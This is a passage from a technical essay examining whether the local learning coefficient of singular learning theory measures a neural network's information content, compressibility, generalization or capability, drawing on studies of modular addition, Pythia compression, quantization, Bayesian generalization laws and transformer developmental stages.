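The coefficient depends on how the weights produce the function, so it also depends on the architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1. Its output is w⁸ times a simple function, which returns its input unchanged, plus (1 − w⁸) times a table of random answers. When the simple function is correct, λ = 1/2. When the random table is correct, λ = 1/16, because moving w slightly away from 0 barely changes w⁸. By this measure, the simple function is eight times as complex as the random table. Lau and colleagues admit that the example is contrived and suggest that the coefficient may depend less on the architecture in real neural networks.

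Cullen and colleagues tested how the coefficient depends on width, in networks that learn modular addition. The task is to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by p, as on a clock with p hours. Each network has K hidden units, which square their inputs, and the researchers derived a formula for its coefficient at the end of training:

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

The derivation is a count of directions. Each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights, one for each possible value of each of the two numbers, and p outgoing weights, one for each possible answer. Doubling all the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the unit's contribution unchanged. This frees one direction per unit and leaves 3p − 1. For p = 53, two widths give:

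| Hidden units K | Weights | 2λ by the formula | λ by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 40,704 | 40,448 | 20,224 |
| 512 | 81,408 | 80,896 | 40,448 |

Doubling a network's width doubles the coefficient. In the experiments, the measured coefficient also grew in proportion to width, but networks of every width eventually generalized, learning to add pairs of numbers they had not trained on. They did so through grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on new data. A network with twice the coefficient was therefore no better at the task.

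The formula gives a reference value, not an exact prediction for each trained network. It assumes that all the hidden units do different things and that the network isn't too wide (for p = 53, the researchers' condition puts the limit at about 1,900 units). It is also slightly too high for this task. Adding a constant to all of a unit's incoming weights for the first number and subtracting it from those for the second leaves the unit's output unchanged for every valid pair. This is a second free direction, so the coefficient can be at most K(3p − 2)/2. The correction is under 1% and doesn't affect the growth with width. The experiments can't confirm the values in the table either, because Cullen and colleagues treat their estimates as correct only up to an unknown scale.

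They conclude that a wide network isn't just a narrow one with redundant units added, because then the coefficient would not depend on width. This doesn't quite follow, since redundant units can also raise the coefficient. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can add up to p/2, or 26.5 for p = 53, because the loss still constrains those p weights. A unit in full use adds 79 by the formula. The coefficient could therefore grow with width even if the extra units did nothing, but it would less than double when the width doubled. The observed growth was proportional to width, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

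If the estimator's settings stay fixed, comparing local learning coefficients across architectures can help show whether a larger network uses its extra units, but it can't show which network is more capable.

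## Complexity as compressibility

A network with a low local learning coefficient λ takes fewer bits to describe, so it should be easier to compress. This is the best support for premise (1), that λ measures how much information about the data the weights hold. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) define a model's complexity in nearly the same words as the premise. They prove a theorem linking λ to the length of a message, then compress language models to test the link in practice.

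### Two-part codes

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a dataset in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has the same network architecture. The sender can use a two-part code, which means training the network, transmitting its weights, and then transmitting the data in a code based on the network's predictions. An outcome that the network gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%. Better weights shorten the message about the data, but stating the weights more precisely takes more bits.

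Exact weights would take infinitely many bits to send, so the sender instead specifies a region of weight space in which all settings give nearly the same predictions. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a list of such regions, with shorter codes for larger regions. A region that fills an eighth of the space takes 3 bits, and one that fills a thousandth takes about 10. By the volume law, the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum occupy a fraction of the space proportional to ε^λ (if the multiplicity m is 1). Specifying that region takes λ·log₂(1/ε) bits plus a constant.

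The best tolerance depends on the amount of data. With n data points, a tolerance of ε can add nε to the message about the data, while describing the weights takes λ·ln(1/ε). (Lengths are in natural-log units of about 1.44 bits each.) The total length is smallest at ε = λ/n. At that tolerance, describing the weights takes λ·ln n − λ·ln λ, and rounding them adds λ to the message about the data. Of these terms, only λ·ln n grows with n.

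The theorem of Urdshals and colleagues makes this exact. They compare the message with the code that someone who knew the true distribution would use. For a suitable two-part code,

excess length = λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a bounded term.

For a million data points, the leading term is about 1,000 bits if λ = 50 and 2,000 bits if λ = 100. In a regular model with d parameters, this term is (d/2)·log n, which is the classical result.

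A higher λ lengthens the compressed message, and only a lower loss can offset this. Suppose one of two solutions to the same problem has a λ higher by 50 and a loss lower by 0.001. Over 100,000 data points, its lower loss shortens the message by 100 units, but its higher λ lengthens it by 576. Over a million, the figures are 1,000 and 691, so the more complex solution gives the shorter message only for the larger dataset.

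The theorem uses the global coefficient λ, not the local one, and assumes that the data points are independent and that some weight setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues say that their framework isn't strong enough for drawing conclusions about what a base model (one trained only to predict text) can do, as opposed to how well it compresses internet text. The framework also doesn't yet explain the gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

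### From the coefficient to bits per weight

Engineers usually compress a network by quantization, which means rounding each weight to one of a limited number of levels. Sixteen levels take 4 bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument that connects the number of bits to the local coefficient of a trained network:

1. Rounding to a grid with spacing h moves the weights to another point in a small cell around w*. With d weights, the cell's volume is proportional to h^d.
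2. The loss rises by less than ε if the whole cell lies inside the low-loss region. As a stand-in for this condition, they require only that the cell's volume be no larger than the region's, so h^d ≤ ε^λ.
3. The number of levels is proportional to 1/h, so each weight takes about log₂(1/h) bits.

Taking logarithms gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε).

Here are two invented models with a million weights each and a tolerance of 0.001, for which log₂(1/ε) is about 10:

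| Model | λ | λ/d | Bits per weight | Size of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 125 kilobytes |
| B | 200,000 | 0.2 | 2 | 250 kilobytes |

Model B needs twice as much storage as Model A. The calculation doesn't use the models' losses or their scores on any task, so B could perform better than A, equally well, or worse.

The stand-in in step (2) makes the estimate optimistic. For example, if the loss is w₁² with w₂ free, both weights lie between −1 and 1, and ε = 1/256, then w₁ has to be within 1/16 of its best value. That takes 16 levels, or 4 bits, while w₂ needs no bits. The average is 2 bits per weight, as the formula gives, but the formula describes a code that uses bits only for weights that affect the loss. Ordinary quantization uses the same number of levels for every weight, so it needs 4 bits for each.

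### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation between the local learning coefficient, λ, and compressibility on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They estimated λ for each checkpoint. They also rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels and recorded the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They chose that threshold because the loss curves bend at around that point.

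Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more levels. The relation was close to linear over a large part of training, with R² about 0.98 (a perfect fit would give 1). Other tolerances gave similar curves. The formula predicts that λ is linearly related to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but over a short range this is hard to distinguish from a linear relation with the number of levels itself.

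The fits don't cover whole training runs. Urdshals and colleagues left out everything after step 90,000 because the original runs seemed unstable there. They also dropped step 90,000 itself for the 14-million and 70-million models, where their quantization method failed, and fitted the lines to only some of the remaining checkpoints. Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave a looser relation:

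| Method | Relation to the estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Cruder rounding, with levels spread over the full range of the weights | Levels needed rise with λ, but straight lines fit less well |
| Replacing matrices with products of smaller ones | Size needed mostly rises with λ, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerable noise mostly falls as λ rises |
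| Adding equal noise to all weights | More complicated, probably because the weights change in size during training |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Loss curves too uneven for a comparison |

The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because λ rises smoothly throughout training in most of these models, and anything else that rises steadily would also correlate with compressibility. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the levels against the training step gives similar curves.

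Steepness could also explain part of the relation. For the loss k·w², with w between −1 and 1, specifying the weight at tolerance ε takes ½·log₂(1/ε) + ½·log₂ k bits. Raising k from 1 to 16 adds 2 bits at every tolerance but leaves λ at 1/2. At a tolerance of 0.5, the term that depends on λ is only half a bit. Steeper directions also contribute more to the estimate of λ. So if the valley around the weights became steeper during training, both the estimate and the number of levels would rise with no change in the true λ.

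The estimates can't be right in absolute terms either. They are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. With λ = 500 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula would compress an entire language model to 500 bits, the size of about 60 characters of plain text. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the method's unsolved problems and compare estimates only within one model at fixed settings.

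A tolerance of 0.5 is also large, since it allows the model's typical probability for the correct token to fall by 39%. In the earlier example of nested brackets, losing the ability would raise the average loss by 0.00045, so a compressed model could lose a thousand abilities of that size and stay within the tolerance. Even if λ were perfectly related to compressibility, the relation would therefore be about average prediction rather than any particular skill.

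### What the stored information is about

Premise (1) is fairly accurate as a claim about quantity, since the coefficient does seem to track how much information about the data the weights have to encode. But a bit about a phone number adds as much to the coefficient as a bit about grammar, and which one helps depends on the task. Urdshals and colleagues make a similar point about compression, noting that much of a model's capacity goes to memorization, which may be irrelevant to a given capability.

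Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed part of the information from a language model with 7 billion parameters and tested what it could still do. In three late layers, they measured how strongly the average loss curves in each direction of weight space. They then set the weights to zero along the flattest directions. The edited model kept very different shares of its original scores:

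| Task | Share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized training text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model correctly set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160 but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. The missing information would have seemed useless to someone who tested only logic, but useful to someone who tested arithmetic.

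Some information about the training data makes a model worse. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the images had random labels. It reproduced 81.6% of those labels before a similar edit and 3.5% after, while its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edited classifier was more accurate even though it had learned less in the sense of premise (2), that a model holding more information about the data has learned more.

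These experiments didn't estimate λ, but they suggest a limit to premise (1). Merullo and colleagues explain that each memorized example makes the loss steep in its own direction, so the loss averaged over many examples is nearly flat in all these directions. Flat directions add little to an estimate of λ, so the estimate may undercount details that matter for only a few examples. Memorized content can still raise the coefficient of an attention head, however.

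### Compressed models that keep their scores

Engineers routinely round the weights of language models from 16 bits to 8 or 4, often with little loss in performance. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models at different precisions. These are the average scores on one set of benchmarks:

| Parameters | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
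|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 74.06 | 73.11 |
| 70 billion | 84.40 | 84.00 |
| 405 billion | 86.79 | 86.78 |

Newer models can be just as robust to rounding. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 scored 81.3% on data-engineering tasks with 16-bit weights and 80.0% with 4-bit weights. These scores don't show whether rounding damaged other abilities. *Towards Green AI* (2026) finds that larger models usually withstand 4-bit rounding better than smaller ones.

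More bits don't guarantee a better score. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and 65.1% at 8 bits. How far accuracy fell depended strongly on the model and the rounding scheme.

None of these tests measured λ, and rounding a model's weights does not necessarily lower it. The model may have been easy to compress because its λ was already low. The scores do show that the model can lose three quarters of its stored bits with almost no effect on the tested tasks. A comparison between models that perform equally well but need different numbers of bits is more relevant to the argument that a more complex model is more capable.

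In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) trained small transformers with different learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights. At a similar loss, models trained with a larger learning rate degraded less when rounded to 3 or 4 bits. In another comparison, a different schedule for lowering the learning rate both improved the loss and reduced the damage from rounding. So a model that is harder to compress is not always better.

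When the learning rate fell near the end of training for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the loss improved and the damage from rounding rose sharply. Someone who saw only that run could easily have taken resistance to compression for a sign of quality. But in their own runs, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found about the same damage after training on 10 billion tokens as after 100 billion, once the learning rate had fallen. They link the damage to steeper curvature, so these differences in compressibility may have little to do with λ.

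### Error correction and the length of a program

The coefficient differs from the length of a program, and from the length of the shortest program that does the same job (the Kolmogorov complexity). *Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) shows this with a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program written on its tape. The machine misreads symbols of the program with a small probability. These probabilities can vary continuously, so they act as weights, and a program that runs without misreadings is a single point in the weight space.

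Suppose the machine misreads one symbol with probability w, and a single misreading spoils the output. In this set-up the loss grows as the square of the probability of a wrong output, so it behaves like w², and the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If the program instead reads the symbol three times and takes a majority vote, the output is wrong only if at least two readings fail, which has a probability of about 3w². The loss then behaves like w⁴, and the symbol adds only 1/4 to λ, even though the program with the vote may be longer.

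The instructions for the vote can also go wrong, so error correction doesn't always lower the total. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) therefore state the result only for a chosen set of possible errors. If the set contains d errors and the program still gives the right output after any C of them, the coefficient for that set is at most d/(2(C + 1)). One of their examples is a small program that checks whether a string contains the letter A. On the inputs they consider, 24 of its 30 possible misreadings leave the output correct when they occur alone. If only those 24 can occur, the coefficient is at most 6, compared with the general limit of 12.

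This is compatible with the theorem on two-part codes that Murfet co-authored. These codes give short descriptions to solutions that fill a large volume, and a program that tolerates errors fills more volume than a fragile one. If two programs have the same length and outputs, the more robust one can therefore have the lower coefficient.

Nobody knows whether training favours error correction in neural networks. Murfet suggests looking at backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when another head stops working. If backup heads lower λ as the majority vote does, a network could become more reliable while its λ fell.

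## Complexity and generalization error

A model's generalization error is its error on new data from the same source as its training data. Watanabe proved that, for a Bayesian learner, the part of this error due to limited data is proportional to the learning coefficient λ. If two solutions reach the same loss, we should therefore expect the one with the lower coefficient to predict better. This is the opposite of statement (4), that the model with the higher coefficient is more capable.

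### The λ/n law

After n training examples, a Bayesian learner's distribution over weight settings, called the posterior, favours the settings that fit those examples well. The learner can then predict in two ways. Bayes prediction averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. Gibbs prediction draws one setting at random from the posterior and uses that setting alone. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, derived the expected loss of each method on new data when n is large:

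- **Bayes prediction:** L₀ + λ/n
- **Gibbs prediction:** L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

L₀ is the lowest loss that any weight setting can reach, and the proof assumes that some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. The singular fluctuation, ν, reflects how much the log-probabilities the model gives to the data vary across weight settings in the posterior. If all the settings agreed, averaging their predictions would not reduce the loss, and ν would be zero.

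In a regular model with d parameters, λ and ν both equal d/2, so averaging halves the excess loss from d/n to d/(2n). In singular models, λ and ν usually differ. Mathematicians can calculate λ from the geometry of the loss, but *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) notes that the geometrical meaning of ν is still unknown.

The λ/n term follows from the free energy, which for a whole model is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the training data before anyone chooses the weights. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives its leading terms as n·L₀ + λ·ln n. The probability of n + 1 examples is the probability of the first n times the probability of the next one given those n. The expected loss on the next example is therefore the difference between two free energies:

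L₀ + λ·(ln(n + 1) − ln n) ≈ L₀ + λ/n.

(A full proof also has to show that the smaller terms don't spoil the subtraction.)

Watanabe compared the law with simulations of models of six sizes, written H. The measured error in this table is the Bayes loss minus the loss of the true distribution:

| H | Predicted error, λ/n | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 6.215 |
| 2 | – | 3.013 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.0284 |
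| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0308 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.0330 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.0350 |

The two smallest models were too simple to represent the true distribution, and their errors were at least about a hundred times as large as those of the other models. Increasing H beyond 3 could not lower the achievable loss. It only raised λ, and the error rose with it.

### Weighing complexity against loss

Suppose two solutions have the same loss L₀ and the same number of training examples, n = 1,000,000, but one has λ = 2,000 and the other has λ = 1,000. Their λ/n terms are 0.002 and 0.001 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm). The simpler solution is better by 0.001 nats, so it gives the correct answer a probability about 0.1% higher in relative terms.

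Now suppose that the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower. Its complexity still adds 0.001 more to its generalization error, but the total is 0.009 lower. In general, the more complex solution predicts better once n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Here that is 1,000/0.01, or 100,000 examples.

The coefficient alone therefore isn't enough to rank the two solutions. Its effect on generalization error also shrinks as the data grow. With a billion examples, the same difference of 1,000 in λ would change that error by only a millionth of a nat, and almost any difference in loss would outweigh it.

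Under Gibbs prediction, even when two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ can generalize worse. In an invented example, a solution with λ = 1,000 and ν = 900 has an excess loss of 1,900/n, while one with λ = 1,200 and ν = 600 has an excess loss of 1,800/n. This matters because people normally test a single trained network, which is closer to Gibbs prediction than to an average over the posterior.

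### Does the law hold for ordinary training?

Levine stresses that the law is exact for Bayesian learning but not for gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to lower the loss. The law also covers only new data from the training distribution. Lau and colleagues expected the local coefficient to be useful outside the Bayesian setting but wrote that nobody knew whether it would still be connected to generalization there.

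Muta and Imaizumi have since proved a weaker result that doesn't depend on how the network was trained. It applies to weights close to a global minimum of the population loss and assumes, among other things, that the loss is a smooth (analytic) function of the weights. With high probability, the loss on new data then exceeds the training loss by at most

96·√(2λ·L·B/n) + smaller terms.

Here B is the largest possible loss on one example near the minimum, and L measures how quickly the loss changes with the weights. With B = L = 1 and n = 1,000,000, the main term is 4.3 for λ = 1,000 and 6.1 for λ = 2,000. Since no loss can exceed 1 in this example, neither bound gives any information. For λ = 1,000, the main term falls below 1 only after about 18 million examples.

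This is an upper bound on the error, so a smaller λ improves the guarantee without necessarily improving the network. Muta and Imaizumi give the example of a linear network with three layers of weights, where the correct output is always zero. Setting any one layer to zero gives a network that never makes an error. With 100 inputs, hidden layers of 50 and 20 units, and 10 outputs, λ is 500 if the first layer is zero, 250 if the middle one is, and 100 if the last one is. The largest of the three error bounds is more than twice the smallest, even though all three networks are perfect.

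The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. They separately varied the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and the momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum each gave a lower estimated λ and a higher test accuracy. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it couldn't account for the differences.

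This is what we would expect from the λ/n law. But each training setting may affect λ and accuracy separately, so lowering λ by some other means might not improve accuracy. The experiment is still a direct counterexample to the idea that the more complex of two trained networks is usually better.

### Free energy and the critical sample size

A Bayesian learner also has to divide its posterior between different regions of weight space. The local free energy of the region around a solution is, to leading order,

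F = n·L + λ·ln n,

where L is the solution's loss. This is the same trade-off as in the two-part codes. If one region's free energy is lower by D, its share of the posterior is e^D times as large.

Take a complex solution whose loss is lower by 0.01 and whose λ is higher by 50. It takes over when 0.01·n exceeds 50·ln n, which happens at about 54,500 examples:

| Examples n | Gain from lower loss, 0.01·n | Cost of complexity, 50·ln n | Solution with lower free energy | Solution with lower expected Bayes loss |
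|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | Simple | Simple |
| 20,000 | 200 | 495 | Simple | Complex |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | Equal | Complex |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | Complex | Complex |

The last two columns differ at 20,000 examples. By the λ/n law, the complex solution predicts better from 50/0.01 = 5,000 examples onwards. But the free energy adds up the prediction loss over the whole training set, including the early examples on which the complex solution would have done worse. Between 5,000 and 54,500 examples, the learner therefore stays with the simple solution even though the complex one would predict better. Watanabe notes more generally that the model with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalization error.

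Near 54,500 examples, each further example adds about 0.009 to the complex solution's advantage, so that solution's share of the posterior can grow from 1% to 99% over about 1,000 examples. This explains how a gradual increase in data can produce a sudden change in the model. In practice, terms that the formula leaves out and chance variation in the data can shift the point where this happens by thousands of examples.

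A more serious worry is that the formula describes the limit of infinite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a post on singular learning theory (SLT), argues that in large networks the formula's error at realistic amounts of data could be enormous. It also points out that the theory requires the degeneracy to be exact. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.0001·w² has λ = 1/2 because the w² term dominates very close to zero, where the loss is below about 10⁻⁸. A learner with far fewer than 100 million examples can't detect such small differences and will behave as if λ were 1/4.

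Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the formula is accurate enough for a given network. The formula closely predicted when the Bayesian learner would switch solutions in the six-input network of Chen and colleagues, but that network had only 18 parameters.

### Transitions that raise λ and transitions that lower it

The free energy allows two kinds of transition as the data grow.

When the loss falls and λ rises, the learner moves to a solution that fits better but needs the weights to be set more precisely. The switch at 54,500 examples is one such case.

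**When the loss stays nearly level and λ falls**, the learner moves to a simpler solution that fits about equally well. If the losses are equal, the simpler solution has a smaller λ·ln n term from the start, so something else must have delayed the move. The simpler solution may occupy a very small part of weight space. Suppose this puts it at a disadvantage of 100 nats and its λ is lower by 10. The learner then moves to it when 10·ln n reaches 100, at about 22,000 examples.

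In both examples, the expected error falls:

| Change of solution | Change in loss | Change in λ | Change in expected Bayes loss at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a better fit, at 54,500 examples | −0.01 | +50 | −0.0091 |
| To a simpler solution, at 22,000 examples | 0 | −10 | −0.00045 |

Someone who took λ for a measure of ability would read the second change as a setback. Such changes also occur in practice. Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move between solutions with different free energies, and the small regression transformer went through stages in which its estimated λ fell.

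Rises in λ fit more easily with the usual picture of learning in steps. Lau and colleagues describe the loss stepping down as λ steps up. Levine lists proving this pattern for gradient descent as an open problem, even for deep linear networks, whose learning mathematicians can describe exactly. Starting from small weights, such a network learns the strongest relationship between inputs and outputs first, then the next strongest, and the loss plateaus before each step.

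These plateaus lie near saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The usual definition of λ doesn't apply there because it requires a local minimum. Levine suggests measuring the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below. Nobody has yet shown that the resulting exponent rises from one plateau to the next.

### Skalse's objection and Murfet's reply

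A low λ means that a function is easy to specify with the weights of a particular model, but the function itself can still be complicated. Skalse (2023) raised this objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. It applies to the second step of a possible explanation, based on the λ/n law, for why neural networks generalize well: learning favours a low λ, a low λ means a simple function, and simple functions tend to be right.

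Skalse's example was a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of up to degree four. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two parameters, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Many polynomials fit the single data point (1, 1), including the constant 1 and x⁴. Skalse argued that the model would be more likely to learn a high-degree polynomial than a simpler one, because the parameters that produce it can change in more ways without changing the function. A similar model with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points would then generalize badly, even though it satisfied all the assumptions of the theory.

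Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which polynomial had the lower λ, and the doubt was justified. Suppose there are enough data to determine the polynomial. A coefficient of zero that comes from a product of parameters contributes a loss like w₁²·w₂², which adds 1/2 to λ. A non-zero coefficient contributes an ordinary quadratic loss, which also adds 1/2. Every polynomial in the model therefore has λ = 5/2. (If the only data point is (1, 1), every exact fit has λ = 1/2.)

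But Skalse's general claim doesn't depend on this example. Lau and colleagues responded to the objection with their one-weight model, in which a random table of answers has a lower λ than a simple function. They agreed that a bias towards low λ can't by itself explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions.

Murfet also accepted the general claim, but did not consider it a fault in the theory. The length of the shortest program that computes a function is an absolute measure of complexity, while the coefficient is relative to a model. It measures how much information is needed to make nearly correct weights slightly more correct, and that amount can be large even for a function that people find simple.

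Murfet then separated two questions that people often run together:

- How can a model with far more parameters than it seems to need generalize well at all?
- Why do neural networks, of all such models, generalize well on the problems that people give them?

Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first question, apart from gaps such as the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. It doesn't answer the second, though the Gibbs formula narrows that question to why neural networks reach low values of L₀, λ and ν on natural data. Skalse replied that the criticism was exactly that the second question had no answer.

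By the end they agreed on most of the substance. Both accepted that Watanabe's theorems are correct, that λ and program length are different, and that the theory looks promising for studying sudden changes during training. Murfet conceded that some introductory posts had led readers to think the second question was settled. Skalse thought that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real neural networks, but that showing this needs an argument beyond the theorems.

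They still disagreed about how to find that argument. Skalse thought it was more promising to study how a network's architecture maps weights to functions, because functions that correspond to more weight settings are easier to find. Murfet put more value on having reduced the problem to L₀, λ and ν.

The λ/n law gives a reason to expect that, of two trained networks with the same architecture and equal loss, the one with the lower λ will have a smaller error on similar data. But a lower λ isn't evidence that the network has learned the rule a person would consider simplest, or the one that will work on other kinds of data.

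### Two algorithms with the same training loss

An experiment in *Patterning* shows how much can depend on which rule a network finds. Wang and Murfet studied small transformers that classify strings of parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested. In a correctly nested string such as (()), every closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one. The training data left out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of each but the wrong order. A network could therefore classify every training example correctly with either of two algorithms:

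- **Nested** checks that the parentheses match in the right order.
- **Equal-Count** checks only that there are as many opening as closing parentheses.

The Nested algorithm correctly rejects the omitted strings, while the Equal-Count algorithm accepts them. Accuracy on these out-of-distribution strings is therefore close to 100% for Nested and 0% for Equal-Count.

Most networks trained on the original data learned Equal-Count. If training favours a low λ, this suggests that counting was the simpler algorithm for these transformers. But the split between the algorithms also depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the regularization (a penalty that keeps weights small), so this isn't proof.

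Wang and Murfet then tried to change the split by changing the two coefficients. They estimated how strongly each training example affected λ for networks of each type, and generated more of the examples whose effect differed between the types. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`. "Almost equal" strings have two parentheses too many of one kind, and closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for much of their length, as in `))((((`. Both algorithms reject both kinds of string, so the new examples didn't indicate which algorithm was right.

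Before training new networks, Wang and Murfet computed λ for 15 existing ones on each dataset. They then trained 100 networks on each:

| Training data | λ of existing networks, compared with the original data | Mean accuracy of new networks on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | Much higher for Nested, nearly unchanged for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
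| More "almost equal" strings | Much lower for Nested, somewhat lower for Equal-Count | 49.7% |

When Nested became more complex relative to Equal-Count, all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. When Nested became relatively simpler, more networks learned it. In the second case, Wang and Murfet had meant to raise λ for Equal-Count but instead lowered it for both solutions. Still, the proportions shifted in the direction that the free energy predicts for solutions with equal loss.

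On the "almost nested" data, the preference for a lower λ led every network to the algorithm that fails on the omitted strings. The λ/n law does not predict this failure because it covers only data like the training data, on which both algorithms are perfect. Levine makes the same point about safety, arguing that the theory does not imply that the solution with the lowest λ does what its designers intended rather than something that looks the same during training.

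The 15 existing networks also provide a direct test of whether λ measures ability. Wang and Murfet kept the networks' weights fixed and changed the data used to compute λ. For the networks that had learned Nested, λ rose substantially on one dataset and fell substantially on the other, but each network still gave the same answer to any given string.

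## When the coefficient rises, with and without new ability

The best evidence for inferring ability from the local learning coefficient, λ, comes from the small language model in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their paper on two small transformers. λ rose in four of the model's five developmental stages, and the model gained a new ability in three of those four. But λ can also be high because a network has memorized a lot, and in one experiment the networks with higher λ did worse on new problems.

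### A language model that gained abilities as its coefficient rose

The model has two layers of eight attention heads and trained on ordinary text for 50,000 steps. Its stages, LM1 to LM5, went as follows:

| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned | Change in λ | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which | +26.4 | −2.33 |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | +22.5 | −1.22 |
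| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | First part of the induction circuit | −1.57 | −0.18 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | The rest of the induction circuit | +8.62 | −0.40 |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | +1.77 | −0.34 |

Hoogland and colleagues tested what the model had learned in each stage. For LM1, they counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data and compared the model's predictions with these frequencies. The match was closest around the end of the stage, when it was within 0.3 nats of perfect. For LM2, they took 1,000 common sequences of each length and compared the model's loss on the last token with its loss at the same position in ordinary text. The model's advantage on the common sequences grew sharply during this stage. Many of these sequences are pieces of a single word, such as "L/in/ux".

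The induction circuit predicts the next token by copying what followed the current token earlier in the text. This model splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". In the first layer, a previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "urs" is marked as having come after "D". When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer uses that record to find "urs" and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. This is a form of in-context learning, which means using patterns in the input to predict better without changing the weights. The circuit works even for names that never appeared in the training data.

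To track how the circuit formed, the researchers gave the model random token sequences and measured where each head drew its information from. Two first-layer heads drew increasingly on the preceding token during LM3 and LM4. Two second-layer heads began to pick out earlier occurrences of the current token during LM4. In ordinary text, the loss at the 500th token also fell relative to that at the 50th during LM4, so the model was making better use of the earlier text.

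λ fell during LM3, while the first part of this circuit was forming and the loss was still going down. The fall of 1.57 is small beside the rise of 48.9 over the first two stages, but the same stage appeared in all five runs from different starting points. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may have to do with interactions between heads, and leave the explanation open. Someone who read every fall in λ as a loss of ability would have been wrong here.

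The size of a rise is also a poor guide to what the model gained. λ rose by 57.7 over the whole run, 85% of it in LM1 and LM2, when the model learned token pairs and common sequences. A large enough frequency table could have captured both. Hoogland and colleagues chose to study in-context learning because so much of the success of modern transformers depends on it, yet λ rose by only 8.62 as that ability developed. In LM5 the loss fell nearly as much as in LM4, but λ rose only a fifth as much and no new ability appeared in the tests.

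The timing doesn't match exactly either. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to connect with each other during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's in-context learning changed. Part of the coefficient's rise during LM2 may therefore reflect structure for an ability the model gained only thousands of steps later.

### Which attention heads have the highest coefficients

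Premise (2) of the four-step argument is that a model with more information about the data has learned more. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to check this inside the same language model. It estimates a weight-refined coefficient for each of the model's 16 attention heads by letting only that head's weights vary during sampling. This coefficient measures how precisely those weights have to be set, given the rest of the network.

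To find out what each head does, they replaced its output with its average output and looked for the predictions that got worse. From 100,000 samples of training text, they kept the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program then sorted these tokens into four kinds of pattern, and the researchers inspected the results by hand:

- **Induction patterns** repeat a sequence from earlier in the same text.
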